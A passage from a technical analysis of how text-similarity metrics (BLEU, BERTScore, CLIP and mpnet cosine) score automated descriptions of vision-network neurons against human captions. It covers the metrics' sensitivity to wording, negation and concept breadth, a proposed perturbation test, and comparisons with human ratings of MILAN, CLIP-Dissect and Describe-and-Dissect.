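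A cutoff of 0.81 is also low for CLIP, since even CLIP-Dissect's wrong class names averaged about 0.80. Two captions can therefore pass the filter without naming the same thing. The mpnet cosine is more informative because it wasn't used to choose the neurons. It is 0.12, less than half of MILAN's already poor score of 0.28 against class names.

Bai and colleagues don't report the same averages for the neurons they rejected or for captions of different neurons, so we can't tell whether the filter improved agreement, or by how much. The BERTScore results add to the doubt. If Bai and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, the captions' raw score of 0.8482 is about 0.10 after rescaling, roughly half the 0.21 that Hernandez and colleagues report for the whole network. Choosing neurons for agreement should have raised the score, but the two groups' settings probably differed here too. For example, Hernandez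 and colleagues may have compared each caption with the other two and kept the higher score.

A stricter filter would require all three pairs of captions to agree and would use a different encoder from the one that scores the descriptions. Its cutoff should be well above the typical cosine between captions of different neurons. Any such filter removes many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because different people may name different ones. Removing them makes the remaining references more trustworthy, given Oikarinen and colleagues' objection to assuming a single correct text. But these neurons are also the hardest to describe, so a method's score on the rest may be too optimistic.

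Whether this loss matters depends on what the descriptions are for. In a ResNet18, Hernandez and colleagues found that removing neurons whose descriptions mention very different things lowered accuracy much less than removing random neurons. But they also found that these neurons can make a network easier to fool, for example by pasting an unrelated object into an image. Someone auditing a network for such weaknesses would want good descriptions of the neurons that an agreement filter tends to discard.

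Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is too unreliable to serve as the correct answer when comparing methods. Their evidence is strong for the ImageNet ResNet152, since even captions that passed their filter were far apart under mpnet. It is weaker for the whole dataset, because Hernandez and colleagues found less agreement on this network than on any other except the Places365 ResNet152, and nobody has published the same cosine measurements for AlexNet, where agreement is higher.

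## How wording, specificity and concept level move the scores

A description can differ from a human caption in its wording, its level of detail or the breadth of the concept it names. A good metric would take nothing off for rewording, a little for missing detail and a lot for a wrong concept. The first five pairs below come from the appendix of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which prints randomly chosen MILAN descriptions beside a human caption. The last two come from the paper's examples of failures. The BLEU scores use only the printed caption and ignore capitals and commas.

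| Human caption | MILAN | Difference | Single-word BLEU | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hands of a person | Human hands | Wording only | 0.18 | 0 |
| windows and screens | Signs and screens | One of two concepts wrong | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| horizontal lines | Diagonal lines | Wrong attribute | 0.50 | 0 |
| noses | Dog noses | Narrower | 0.50 | 0 |
| fruit, insects, food | Food | Two items missing | 0.14 | undefined |
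| sea life | Similar color patterns | Vague | 0 | 0 |
| the crowd | Athletes | Describes the context | 0 | undefined |

"Human hands" is a correct description, but its BLEU-2 is 0 because it has no two consecutive words in common with the human caption. The highest score in the table goes to "Signs and screens", which is partly wrong but shares the words "and screens" with its caption.

Hernandez and colleagues report BERTScore only as averages over many neurons, so the best evidence on how a single difference between two texts changes embedding-based scores comes from tests on ordinary sentences. Neuron descriptions are much shorter than those sentences, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

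### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Embedding metrics handle rewording far better than BLEU does. Zhang and colleagues examined individual translations and found that BERTScore worked well with synonyms and changes in word order but did not treat "5ft 11in" and "1.80 metres" as the same height.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested BERTScore and BLEU on German sentences with two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and a metric succeeded if it scored the other correct translation higher than every wrong one. BERTScore succeeded on 75.5% of the sentences and BLEU on 36.2%. Since 71% of the sentences had two wrong translations, random scoring would succeed on about 38%, so BLEU did no better than chance.

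BERTScore's success rate fell to 43% on sentences that tested function words, such as prepositions and articles, though there may have been only a handful of these sentences. A wrong article hardly matters in a neuron description, but a wrong preposition can matter a great deal. For example, changing "on top of" to "under" in MILAN's "the area on top of the line" would describe a different part of the image.

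A second experiment by Hanna and Bojar had more worrying results. Each wrong machine translation in their data came with two correct ones, one written independently by a translator and one made by an editor who corrected the machine's text. The table shows how often BERTScore rated one correct translation above the wrong one when the other correct translation served as the reference.

| Error in the wrong translation | Independent reference | Edited reference |
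|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98% | 46% |
| Missing word | 97% | 46% |
| Word order | 97% | 44% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 73% |

When the reference is an edited version of the wrong translation, the two share most of their wording. This overlap pushed BERTScore's accuracy slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, except when the machine had left a word in German. BLEU's accuracy with this reference stayed under 13% for every error type.

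The same problem can easily arise with neuron descriptions. MILAN learned its phrasing from the annotators, so a wrong MILAN description may share more wording with a caption than a correct description from a method with its own style. Hanna and Bojar suggest using BERTScore to compare systems that differ widely, because it is less reliable at telling similar ones apart. Their results date from 2021 and use the original BERTScore software with rescaling.

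Plurals are probably a smaller problem for embeddings than synonyms. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared the cosine similarities of related and random word pairs. Some older encoders distinguished words with a common root from random pairs, but gave words related only in meaning much the same similarities as random pairs. BLEU, by contrast, treats "animal" and "animals" as different words.

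Stock openings can distort any of the metrics. One annotator wrote "picture of white fence beams" for a neuron that MILAN described as "Fencing". MILAN's description is reasonable but shares no words with the caption. The wrong description "picture of human hands" would get a BLEU-2 of 0.32 just for "picture of". A shared opening can also make two embeddings more similar. It makes sense to strip phrases like "picture of" and "areas that look like" from both texts before scoring.

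### When word order matters

A metric should ignore word order in "animal legs" but not in "blue lines on a white background". If the caption is "white lines on a blue background", all six words of that description match and BLEU-2 is 0.63, even though the colors are swapped.

It is less clear how such a swap affects CLIP's text embeddings. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested encoders of this kind on 5,000 word pairs, comparing the embedding of a text that contains both words with the sum of the words' separate embeddings. The two were nearly as close as they are for Word2Vec, an older method in which word order plays no part, though a standard template around the words may account for some of this closeness. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms that CLIP has trouble choosing between "an orange square and a blue triangle"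 and "an orange triangle and a blue square" for a given image, but argues that this failure arises in matching text to images and that the text embeddings do reflect the order.

The two findings are compatible. The vectors for the two captions may differ in a consistent way that a trained classifier could detect and still have a cosine close to 1, because CLIP text cosine depends only on the size of the difference.

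Some sentence encoders have the opposite problem. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how encoders react to negations and to "fuzzing" (small disturbances of the text), and found that some are highly sensitive to word position. Such an encoder could give "animal legs" a lower score just because of its word order.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Negation tests are relevant to neuron descriptions, even though image captions rarely need "not". The formulas from Compositional Explanations contain NOT, and pairs such as "horizontal" and "vertical" pose the same difficulty as antonyms.

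The encoder behind mpnet cosine can score a contradiction higher than an agreement. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real". The cosine was 0.81 for "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested this encoder alongside newer ones. In the simpler task, the encoder had to place a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to its own negation. The harder task had three candidates that combined negations with antonyms, and only one kept the original meaning, as "not open" does for "closed".

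| Encoder | Simple negation | Negation and antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71% | 31% |
| Average of eight newer encoders | 77% | 59% |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84% | 66% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | not tested | 82% |

The newer encoders are clearly better, especially on the harder task, where all-mpnet-base-v2 does no better than guessing. A general benchmark would not have shown this, because on ordinary sentence pairs the cosines from all-mpnet-base-v2 correlate with human similarity ratings at 0.86, and those from the newer encoders at 0.87 on average. Cao also found that the newer encoders score a negated sentence about as close to the original as a sentence people had rated "roughly equivalent".

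Word overlap explains part of these failures. A negation changes one or two words, while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them, so a test that compares the two also compares high overlap with low overlap. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks. When reversals kept most of the original words and paraphrases kept few, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in 13 of the 18 combinations. When overlap was equal, the two strongest encoders scored a paraphrase higher than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Each condition had only ten sentence pairs, but the contrast is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

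Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, removed the overlap in another way. They edited one detail of an English sentence and checked whether a translation of the original into another language was closer to the original than to the edited version. The translation usually shares few words with either, so overlap gives the edited version little advantage. These are average success rates over 200 languages, where guessing would give 50%:

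| Encoder | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym | Broader term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large instruct | 95% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| LaBSE | 90% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| Paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet | 81% | 70% | 76% | 73% |

A role swap turns "the snake bites the tiger" into "the tiger bites the snake", and a broader term turns "penguin" into "bird". Negation is the easiest edit for most encoders to detect. This is surprising given the results above, but it fits Frias's explanation. Encoders do register negation, but shared words often have a larger effect in natural comparisons.

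The averages include many languages that the encoders saw little of in training, so the same models would probably do better on English alone. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is built on a large language model, does worse than LaBSE, even though LaBSE is older and much smaller. On another of the datasets, success rates fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though the edit still affected one sentence. This is mildly encouraging for neuron descriptions, which are so short that one word is a large part of the text.

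Retraining the encoder to fix the problem makes it worse at other tasks. Truong and colleagues trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on negated and hedged sentences. The "hoax" cosine fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the "no doubt" cosine rose to 0.85. But the score on general similarity tests dropped from 80.3 to 77.5, and the score on clustering dropped from 43.7 to 36.9. Retraining may therefore be a poor choice for scoring neuron descriptions, which depends on general similarity far more than on negation.

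### CLIP and negation

CLIP had little chance to learn negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that only 0.08% of the words in LAION-400M, a public set of image captions of the kind used to train models like CLIP, were negation words. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) plotted CLIP's text embeddings of affirmative and negated captions and found that they overlapped, while those from a text-only sentence encoder formed separate groups.

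*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect in a model that, like CLIP, has separate encoders for images and texts. Adding "not" to a concept moved its text embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. Two vectors of length one at distance d have a cosine of 1 − d²/2, so a distance of 0.31 gives a cosine of about 0.95 between "X" and "not X". This is well above the average of 0.80 for CLIP-Dissect's wrong class names.

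CLIP still encodes negation internally. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier could separate captions from their negations with at least 99% accuracy at the fourth layer of the text encoder in all three CLIP models tested. The two were harder to separate at later layers, and CLIP text cosine uses only the final output.

### Missing, added and wrong detail

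If the caption is "upper portion of animal legs", the description "legs" is true but omits the animal and which part of the legs is meant. Its single-word BLEU is 0.02, almost entirely because of the brevity penalty. With BERTScore, missing detail mostly lowers recall, while added detail, such as describing "noses" as "dog noses", mostly lowers precision. F1 alone doesn't show this difference, so it is worth reporting precision and recall as well.

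A wrong detail is worse than a missing one, but the metrics can score it higher. For the caption "horizontal lines", the description "lines" gets a single-word BLEU of 0.37, while MILAN's "diagonal lines" gets 0.50 because the extra word removes the brevity penalty. BERTScore could easily have the same problem. "Diagonal" and "horizontal" appear in similar contexts, so "diagonal" would match "horizontal" more closely than "lines" does, which would raise recall.

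Tests on translations support this concern. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore stayed high when a translation named English instead of German. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors that distort sentiment, concludes that BERTScore doesn't adequately reflect the error when a single word is changed to its opposite.

Changed numbers may be even harder to detect than negations. Frias examined a deployed system's cosine-based check, meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine of 0.96. The cosine separated changed quantities from faithful rewordings even less well than it separated negations. Some neuron captions depend on a number. Annotators described one ResNet152 neuron as "objects that are in pairs" and "two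 of the same object next to each other", and a metric whose score barely changes when "three" replaces "two" would miss the main point of these captions.

### Vague descriptions

MILAN's description "similar color patterns" could apply to hundreds of neurons. BLEU scores it zero against the human caption "sea life", which is fair for such a vague description, but embedding metrics can score it higher.

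*Computational Analysis of Semantic Connections Between Herman Melville Reading and Writing* (2026) used BERTScore to look for traces of Melville's reading in his own books. Very short, generic sentences got high precision without any real similarity, because their words could find a fairly good match in almost any context. The texts in that study were much longer than a neuron caption, which gave each word more chances to match, so the effect on precision should be smaller with a four-word caption. The risk is larger with cosine similarity, for the same reason that constant descriptions can score well.

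### Lists of concepts

MILAN's description of the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes leaves out the cupcakes. How much should that cost? If CLIP's embedding of a list is close to the sum of its items, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* suggests, we can estimate the answer. Let the list have n items, all scaled to length one, with a cosine of s between any two. The cosine between one item and the whole list is then

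√((1 + (n − 1)s)/n).

For two items with s = 0.20, a description that names only one of them scores 0.77. With s = 0.64, the lowest CLIP average in the earlier results, it scores 0.91. Under CLIP, leaving out half of what the neuron responds to would therefore lower the score by less than 0.1, which is about the size of many differences between methods. With three items and s = 0.64, a description that names only one still scores 0.87.

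The formula uses an exact sum, which real encoders only approximate. It also gives every missing item equal weight. "Food" for "fruit, insects, food" counts as 1 out of 3, which overstates the error because fruit is food and only the insects are really missing. A better score for a list would split both texts at commas and "and", match the items one to one, and count the unmatched items.

### Terrier, dog, pet, animal

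If a neuron fires on all dogs and its human caption is "dogs", the description "terriers" is too narrow, since the neuron also fires on poodles. "Animals" is too broad, since the neuron doesn't fire on horses. "Pets" is both too broad and too narrow, because it includes cats and leaves out stray dogs. BLEU gives all three descriptions a score of 0.

Cosine similarity can score two flawed descriptions differently, but it can't show whether either is too broad or too narrow. It is symmetric, so describing a dog neuron as "animals" gets the same score as describing an animal neuron as "dogs". These errors mislead readers differently. Someone who reads "animals" for a dog neuron will expect it to fire on horses, while someone who reads "dogs" for an animal neuron will overlook most of what it does. BERTScore can't distinguish the two errors for single words either, because its precision and recall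 are then equal.

A wrong concept can even score higher than a correct broader one. In an invented example, an encoder represents eight animal names as unit vectors. "Dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.80, every other pair has 0.30, and "animal" points in the same direction as the sum of the eight vectors. The dot product of "dog" with that sum is 1 + 0.80 + 6 × 0.30 = 3.6, and the sum has length √25.8 = 5.08, so "animal" has a cosine of 3.6/5.08 = 0.71 with "dog". For a dog neuron, the wrong description "cat" therefore scores higher, at 0.80, than the correct description "animal".

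Real encoders probably place "cat" close to "dog", because the two words fit many of the same sentences and similar photographs, though they needn't place "animal" at the center. Words for things that occur together are probably close too. For example, MILAN described a neuron that responds to "the crowd" as "Athletes". Hernandez and colleagues count this as a failure because the athletes are only the context, but an encoder trained on pairs of related texts may still give the two descriptions a fairly high cosine.

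The best published numbers on concept level come from Michail and colleagues, who tested 17 encoders. The exact term scored higher than a broader one in 60% to 93% of cases, depending on the encoder and the dataset. Distinguishing a correct broader term from a wrong but closely related one is harder, but their tests don't include it, and the CLIP studies above concern negation and word order. CLIP-Dissect provides indirect evidence that a closely related wrong term can score well, since many of its high-scoring wrong class names are probably close in meaning to the right ones.

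Checking whether a description is too broad or too narrow requires a different tool, such as a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Michail and colleagues ran one in both directions to check their edited sentences. "This is a terrier" implies "this is a dog", but not the reverse, so running such a model both ways on a description and a caption would show which is broader. These models also make mistakes, though, and were trained mainly on full sentences.

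### A perturbation test

One way to test a text metric before using it is to edit captions in known ways and check whether the scores fall in the right order. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides a template. It starts from a sentence and a paraphrase, and generates a foil, a text that looks like the original but means something else. The metric passes if it scores the paraphrase higher than the foil. The software can negate a sentence, swap roles, delete detail, or substitute antonyms or broader terms. Two annotators checked 200 of the foils and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of each sample.

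The edits to neuron captions are easy enough to write by hand. The table uses the invented caption "the black noses of dogs". Word overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| Group | Edit | Text | Word overlap | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Synonym | the black noses of canines | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Equivalent | Reordering | black dog noses | 0.33 | 0 |
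| Less precise | Missing attribute | the noses of dogs | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Less precise | Broader term | the black noses of animals | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Wrong | Contrasting concept | the black noses of cats | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Wrong | Wrong attribute | the white noses of dogs | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Wrong | Co-occurring concept | the black collars of dogs | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Unrelated | Another neuron's caption | windows and screens | 0 | 0 |

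Every text should score higher than every text in the groups below it in the table, so every equivalent text should outscore every less precise one. Texts in the same group have no required order, because it isn't obvious whether leaving out the color is worse than using a broader term for the animal. The broader term should be only one or two levels more general, since "the black noses of things" would tell a reader very little.

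This gives 23 comparisons per caption. A comparison counts as one violation when the text from the lower group scores higher, and as half a violation when the scores tie, so random scores would give a violation rate of 50%. BLEU-2 has 8 violations here, or 35%. It gives "black dog noses" the same score as "windows and screens", and it can't distinguish dogs' noses from cats' if the description uses any word other than "dogs".

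The 12 comparisons between a wrong text and one that is equivalent or less precise matter more than the overall rate. BLEU-2 has 5 violations among them, 1 in the six comparisons where the texts have the same word overlap and 4 in the other six. Reporting the two rates separately shows whether a metric fails to distinguish the concepts at all or mostly reflects word overlap, a distinction central to Frias's study. A fuller test would also include negations, numbers and lists with an item missing.

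About 100 captions would give 2,300 comparisons, enough to see large differences between metrics. The captions should come from neurons in several layers, so that the test covers colors and textures as well as objects. A second person should check that each edit belongs in its group. Comparisons from the same caption aren't independent, so error bars should come from resampling whole captions. The test should use the same encoder, encoder layer and rescaling that will later be used to score the descriptions. BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 are worth testing separately, since they may fail on different edits.

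## Where the metrics and human raters rank methods differently

Editing a caption shows whether a metric reacts sensibly to one change. A metric used to compare description methods must also rank them as people would. Very few studies of neuron descriptions allow this check, but researchers have done it many times for image captions.

### How well the metrics track ratings of image captions

Most of these studies report Kendall's tau, which is the share of caption pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

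In 2021, Hessel and colleagues compared metrics with three sets of human judgments. Flickr8K-Expert has 17,000 expert ratings on a scale of 1 to 4, Flickr8K-CF has 145,000 yes-or-no answers from crowd workers, and Composite has 12,000 ratings of captions from three photo collections. *EXPERT* (2025), which introduces a metric based on a language model, adds results for two newer sets, Polaris and Nebula.

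| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite | Polaris | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.404 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.323 | 0.199 | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.426 |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 0.512 | 0.468 |
| BERTScore | 0.392 | 0.228 | 0.301 | 0.516 | 0.470 |

BERTScore beats BLEU-4 on four of the five sets, but it is no better than the much simpler METEOR, and it ranks last on Composite. Even the better text metrics get many pairs wrong, since a tau of 0.392 means that metric and raters agree on roughly 70% of pairs.

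These correlations depend heavily on the set-up, so they are hard to compare across papers. Hessel and colleagues found that SPICE's correlation on Flickr8K-Expert rises from 0.449 to 0.529 when they first average the three experts' ratings of each caption. On Composite, BLEU-4's correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.50 when the caption that people rated stays among the references.

Another test, Pascal-50S, is closer to comparing two description methods because people chose between two captions. When humans had written both captions but one was wrong, BERTScore picked the preferred caption 96% of the time and BLEU-4 91%. When two algorithms had written the captions, the figures fell to 61% and 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so the metrics are poor at choosing between two machine captions.

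Human preferences also vary between sets of judgments. Pascal-50S has one set with 48 judgments per pair and another with 11. For pairs of correct human captions, BERTScore agrees with the majority 65% of the time in the 48-judgment set, and choosing by length agrees 52% of the time. In the 11-judgment set, BERTScore agrees 54% of the time and choosing by length agrees 65%.

Newer text embeddings may agree better with human raters. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) had crowd workers rate how close descriptions from three older captioning models were to a human description, which other workers had voted the best of twenty. Cosine similarity computed with GPT and Gemini text embeddings correlated with individual raters more strongly than the raters did with each other, while BERTScore correlated with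 raters only as strongly as they did with each other.

This doesn't make the embeddings better judges than people, because a comparison of two people's ratings includes both people's quirks, while a comparison of the embeddings with one person's ratings includes only that person's. If any two raters correlate at 0.5, a perfect measure of their shared opinion would correlate with each of them at √0.5, or about 0.71. The result is still encouraging for cosine similarity, though Murlidaran and Eckstein didn't test the older encoders that researchers use for neuron descriptions.

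The Gemini cosine was also lower for descriptions with errors. It averaged 0.71 for descriptions with no identified error, 0.47 when the model had recognized an important object but left it out, and 0.38 when the description mentioned an object that wasn't there. Weaker models made most of the errors, which may explain some of this drop.

### Why captions of single photographs are only a partial guide

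A neuron description has to say what ten or fifteen images have in common, often only in certain regions. Existing caption datasets cover only scene-level details of single images, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives as the reason for collecting MILANNOTATIONS. A photo caption can just list what is visible, but a neuron's caption requires a choice of how general to be, and people captioning the same neuron choose differently.

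The tests that compare metrics with human ratings may also be too easy. *BEiTScore* (2026) argues that the usual sets of ratings mostly test whether a fairly short caption fits the image overall, and aren't enough to judge a metric. Leaving out a whole stage of training for the paper's metric hardly changed its correlations with human ratings.

The quality of the references also matters. Hessel and colleagues tested metrics on captions in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". BLEU-4 scored the true caption above the altered one 67% of the time with one reference and 83% with four, while BERTScore rose from 89% to 92%. The added references were competent captions of the same photo, whereas a neuron's captions in MILANNOTATIONS often disagree with each other.

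A metric that works well on ordinary photo captions can do worse than a trivial baseline when the references are unreliable. Hessel and colleagues tested metrics on 2,800 expert-rated descriptions of Twitter images, written for people who can't see them. Since no reference descriptions existed, they used the text of the tweet as the reference, though it often isn't about what the image shows. BERTScore was the best of the text-only metrics, with a tau of 0.15, but the length of the description alone reached 0.25.

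When only a few systems are compared, a metric can correlate highly with human judgments by chance. BERTScore recall's high correlation, reported earlier, came from only twelve captioning systems. Hessel and colleagues point out that someone could try ten metrics that assign random scores to twelve systems, keep the best, and appear to have found a good metric. They put the average correlation of the best one at 0.91, which looks too high. Over twelve systems, a random score's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the best of ten should average about 0.46. The risk exists with either figure, and it is much greater with only three or four methods, as in the neuron studies.

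### What people thought of the neuron descriptions

Bai and colleagues, who developed Describe-and-Dissect, ran the largest human comparison of these methods. They took 800 neurons from the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from the ResNet-18 trained on Places365, spread evenly over four layers of each network. For each neuron, Mechanical Turk workers saw the ten images with the highest mean activation and one description from each of four methods. For one neuron, the choices were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns".

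Workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each description was accurate for most of the ten images, then picked the best of the four descriptions. Three workers judged each neuron, for 3,000 responses in total.

| Network | Measure | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Mean rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
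| ResNet-18 | Mean rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet-18 | Chosen as best | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect is clearly first and CLIP-Dissect clearly second on both networks. The gaps between them are many times the uncertainties Bai and colleagues report, which are 0.02 to 0.06 for each mean.

MILAN and Network Dissection are nearly tied in the human ratings. MILAN leads by 0.07 on ResNet-50, and Network Dissection leads by 0.19 on ResNet-18. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, these leads are about 1.5 and 2.3 standard errors, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because several ratings concern the same neuron. Although Network Dissection leads on ResNet-18, workers there chose MILAN as the best about three more times.

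MILAN's BERTScore against human captions was about 0.1 higher than Network Dissection's on both versions of ResNet152, yet raters saw little difference between the two methods on similar networks. MILAN imitates the annotators' phrasing, which helps when its descriptions are compared with their captions but not when a rater looks at images. The two studies may also have run different versions of Network Dissection, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

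### How noisy are the ratings?

Bai and colleagues discarded every response in which the description the worker chose as best wasn't among those they had rated highest. This removed 813 of the 3,000 responses, or 27%.

The filter can't remove all careless work. Suppose a worker picks four ratings and a favorite completely at random. The favorite then has the highest rating, or ties for it, with probability

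(1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ + 5³)/5⁴ = 225/625 = 0.36.

So more than a third of random responses would pass. If random clicking were the only cause of rejected responses, about 42% of all responses and about a fifth of those Bai and colleagues kept would have been random. The true shares are probably lower, because a careful worker can also contradict an earlier rating. Random responses move every method's score toward the middle of the scale, so they would make differences between methods harder to detect but wouldn't change the order.

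In an earlier study, Oikarinen and Weng also had three workers rate descriptions from 1 to 5 against ten images. As a check, they included some descriptions picked at random from CLIP-Dissect's word list, which averaged 2.61. If the workers in both studies used the scale the same way, MILAN's 3.21 is only 0.60 above random descriptions, while Describe-and-Dissect's 4.15 is 1.54 above them.

The metrics and human raters may not have ranked the methods differently. CLIP-Dissect averaged 3.44 over the same four layers of ResNet-50 in the earlier study and 3.67 in the later one. That difference of 0.23 is larger than either gap between MILAN and Network Dissection. In the later study, workers saw CLIP-Dissect's label beside three others, and the filter removed some of their responses. Either change could have moved the average.

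Careful human raters also disagree with each other. Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge 500 CLIP-Dissect descriptions as a match, a partial match or no match. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68% of the neurons and directly contradicted each other on only 2.4%.

### The same methods scored against human captions

Bai and colleagues also scored three of the methods against MILANNOTATIONS, using the 103 neurons of the ImageNet ResNet152 that they had selected because at least two captions agreed. The table shows those scores beside the ratings.

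| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | Tau with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, ResNet-50 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 | |
| Human rating, ResNet-18 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 | |
| CLIP text cosine | 0.7698 | 0.7390 | 0.7766 | 1/3 |
| BERTScore | 0.8472 | 0.8368 | 0.8489 | 1/3 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.1391 | 0.1970 | 0.1089 | −1/3 |

The human raters rank Describe-and-Dissect first, CLIP-Dissect second and MILAN third. CLIP text cosine and BERTScore also rank Describe-and-Dissect first but put MILAN above CLIP-Dissect. They match the raters on two of the three pairs, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Mpnet cosine ranks CLIP-Dissect first, MILAN second and Describe-and-Dissect last. It matches the raters on only one pair, so tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

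These values are weak evidence because each is based on only three methods. Three methods can be ranked in six orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would get a tau of 1/3 or higher half the time. It would match the raters perfectly one time in six, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence. With four methods, a random ranking would match perfectly about 4% of the time (1/24). With five, about 4% of random rankings would match perfectly or have just one neighboring pair swapped.

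In all four layers, CLIP-Dissect ranks last by CLIP text cosine and BERTScore but first by mpnet cosine. The order of MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect is less consistent across layers. MILAN leads in layer 3 by CLIP text cosine and in layer 1 by BERTScore, and the two tie to four decimals in layer 3 by BERTScore.

Dani and colleagues argued that small BERTScore differences can still indicate a reliable ranking. Describe-and-Dissect's average lead over MILAN is 0.0017 on the raw scale, or about 0.01 after rescaling if the encoder was RoBERTa-large. Raters also favored Describe-and-Dissect, by a much larger gap of 0.94 on ResNet-50, but the BERTScore lead changes sign between layers, so it doesn't establish a reliable ranking by itself.

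Bai and colleagues later cite this experiment as evidence that CLIP text cosine is a stronger indicator than mpnet cosine of whether free-text descriptions are conceptually related, but the experiment shows only that the two encoders disagree. CLIP's ranking is closer to the workers' ratings, which gives some support for using it, but choosing CLIP because it ranks Describe-and-Dissect first would be circular.

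### One word for every neuron

Bai and colleagues then gave all 103 neurons the same description, "depictions". This constant description scored better on average than all three methods on every metric. "People" in the table means the similarity between different annotators' captions for the same neuron.

| Metric | Text | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
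| CLIP text cosine | "depictions" | 0.7746 | 0.7988 | 0.7900 | 0.7820 | 0.7864 |
| CLIP text cosine | Best method | 0.7454 | 0.7872 | 0.7893 | 0.7825 | 0.7766 |
| CLIP text cosine | People | 0.7643 | 0.7976 | 0.8026 | 0.7845 | 0.7884 |
| mpnet cosine | "depictions" | 0.2491 | 0.2513 | 0.2483 | 0.2501 | 0.2496 |
| mpnet cosine | Best method | 0.1962 | 0.1850 | 0.2039 | 0.1995 | 0.1970 |
| mpnet cosine | People | 0.1124 | 0.1167 | 0.1279 | 0.1252 | 0.1215 |
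| BERTScore | "depictions" | 0.8513 | 0.8597 | 0.8580 | 0.8475 | 0.8541 |
| BERTScore | Best method | 0.8426 | 0.8475 | 0.8519 | 0.8539 | 0.8489 |
| BERTScore | People | 0.8392 | 0.8467 | 0.8490 | 0.8501 | 0.8482 |

The constant wins 10 of the 12 within-layer comparisons. It loses to Describe-and-Dissect in layer 4, by 0.0005 under CLIP and 0.0064 under BERTScore. It scores twice as high by mpnet cosine as people's captions do against each other.

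CLIP-Dissect's labels are usually single words, but that alone can't explain why CLIP text cosine and BERTScore put it last, because the single word "depictions" gets the highest average by both metrics. The choice of word must matter as well. CLIP-Dissect often names a specific object where the neuron detects a simpler pattern, such as "zebra" for stripes. A rater who sees zebras or similar stripes among the images might accept "zebra", but the label could score low against a caption that mentions only lines.

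Description length may matter more under mpnet. The two sources of one-word descriptions, the constant and CLIP-Dissect, average 0.25 and 0.20. MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect and the annotators, whose descriptions are usually phrases, all average between 0.11 and 0.14. This would be easy to test by rewriting CLIP-Dissect's labels as phrases or cutting the phrases down to one noun.

### Noisy captions or metrics that reward generic text?

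Bai and colleagues suggest that generic text scored highest because annotators disagreed so much that no specific description could come close to all three captions. Another possible explanation is that the metrics score generic text too highly even when the captions are good.

There is good evidence of noise. If Bai and colleagues averaged each score over the captions, then by the earlier calculation for constant descriptions, the average cosine between captions of randomly chosen neurons is at least the square of the constant's score. Under mpnet, this lower limit is 0.2496², or about 0.06, while captions of the same neuron average only 0.12. Knowing that two captions describe the same neuron therefore raises their expected cosine by at most about 0.06. Under CLIP, the lower limit is 0.62, and captions of the same neuron average 0.79.

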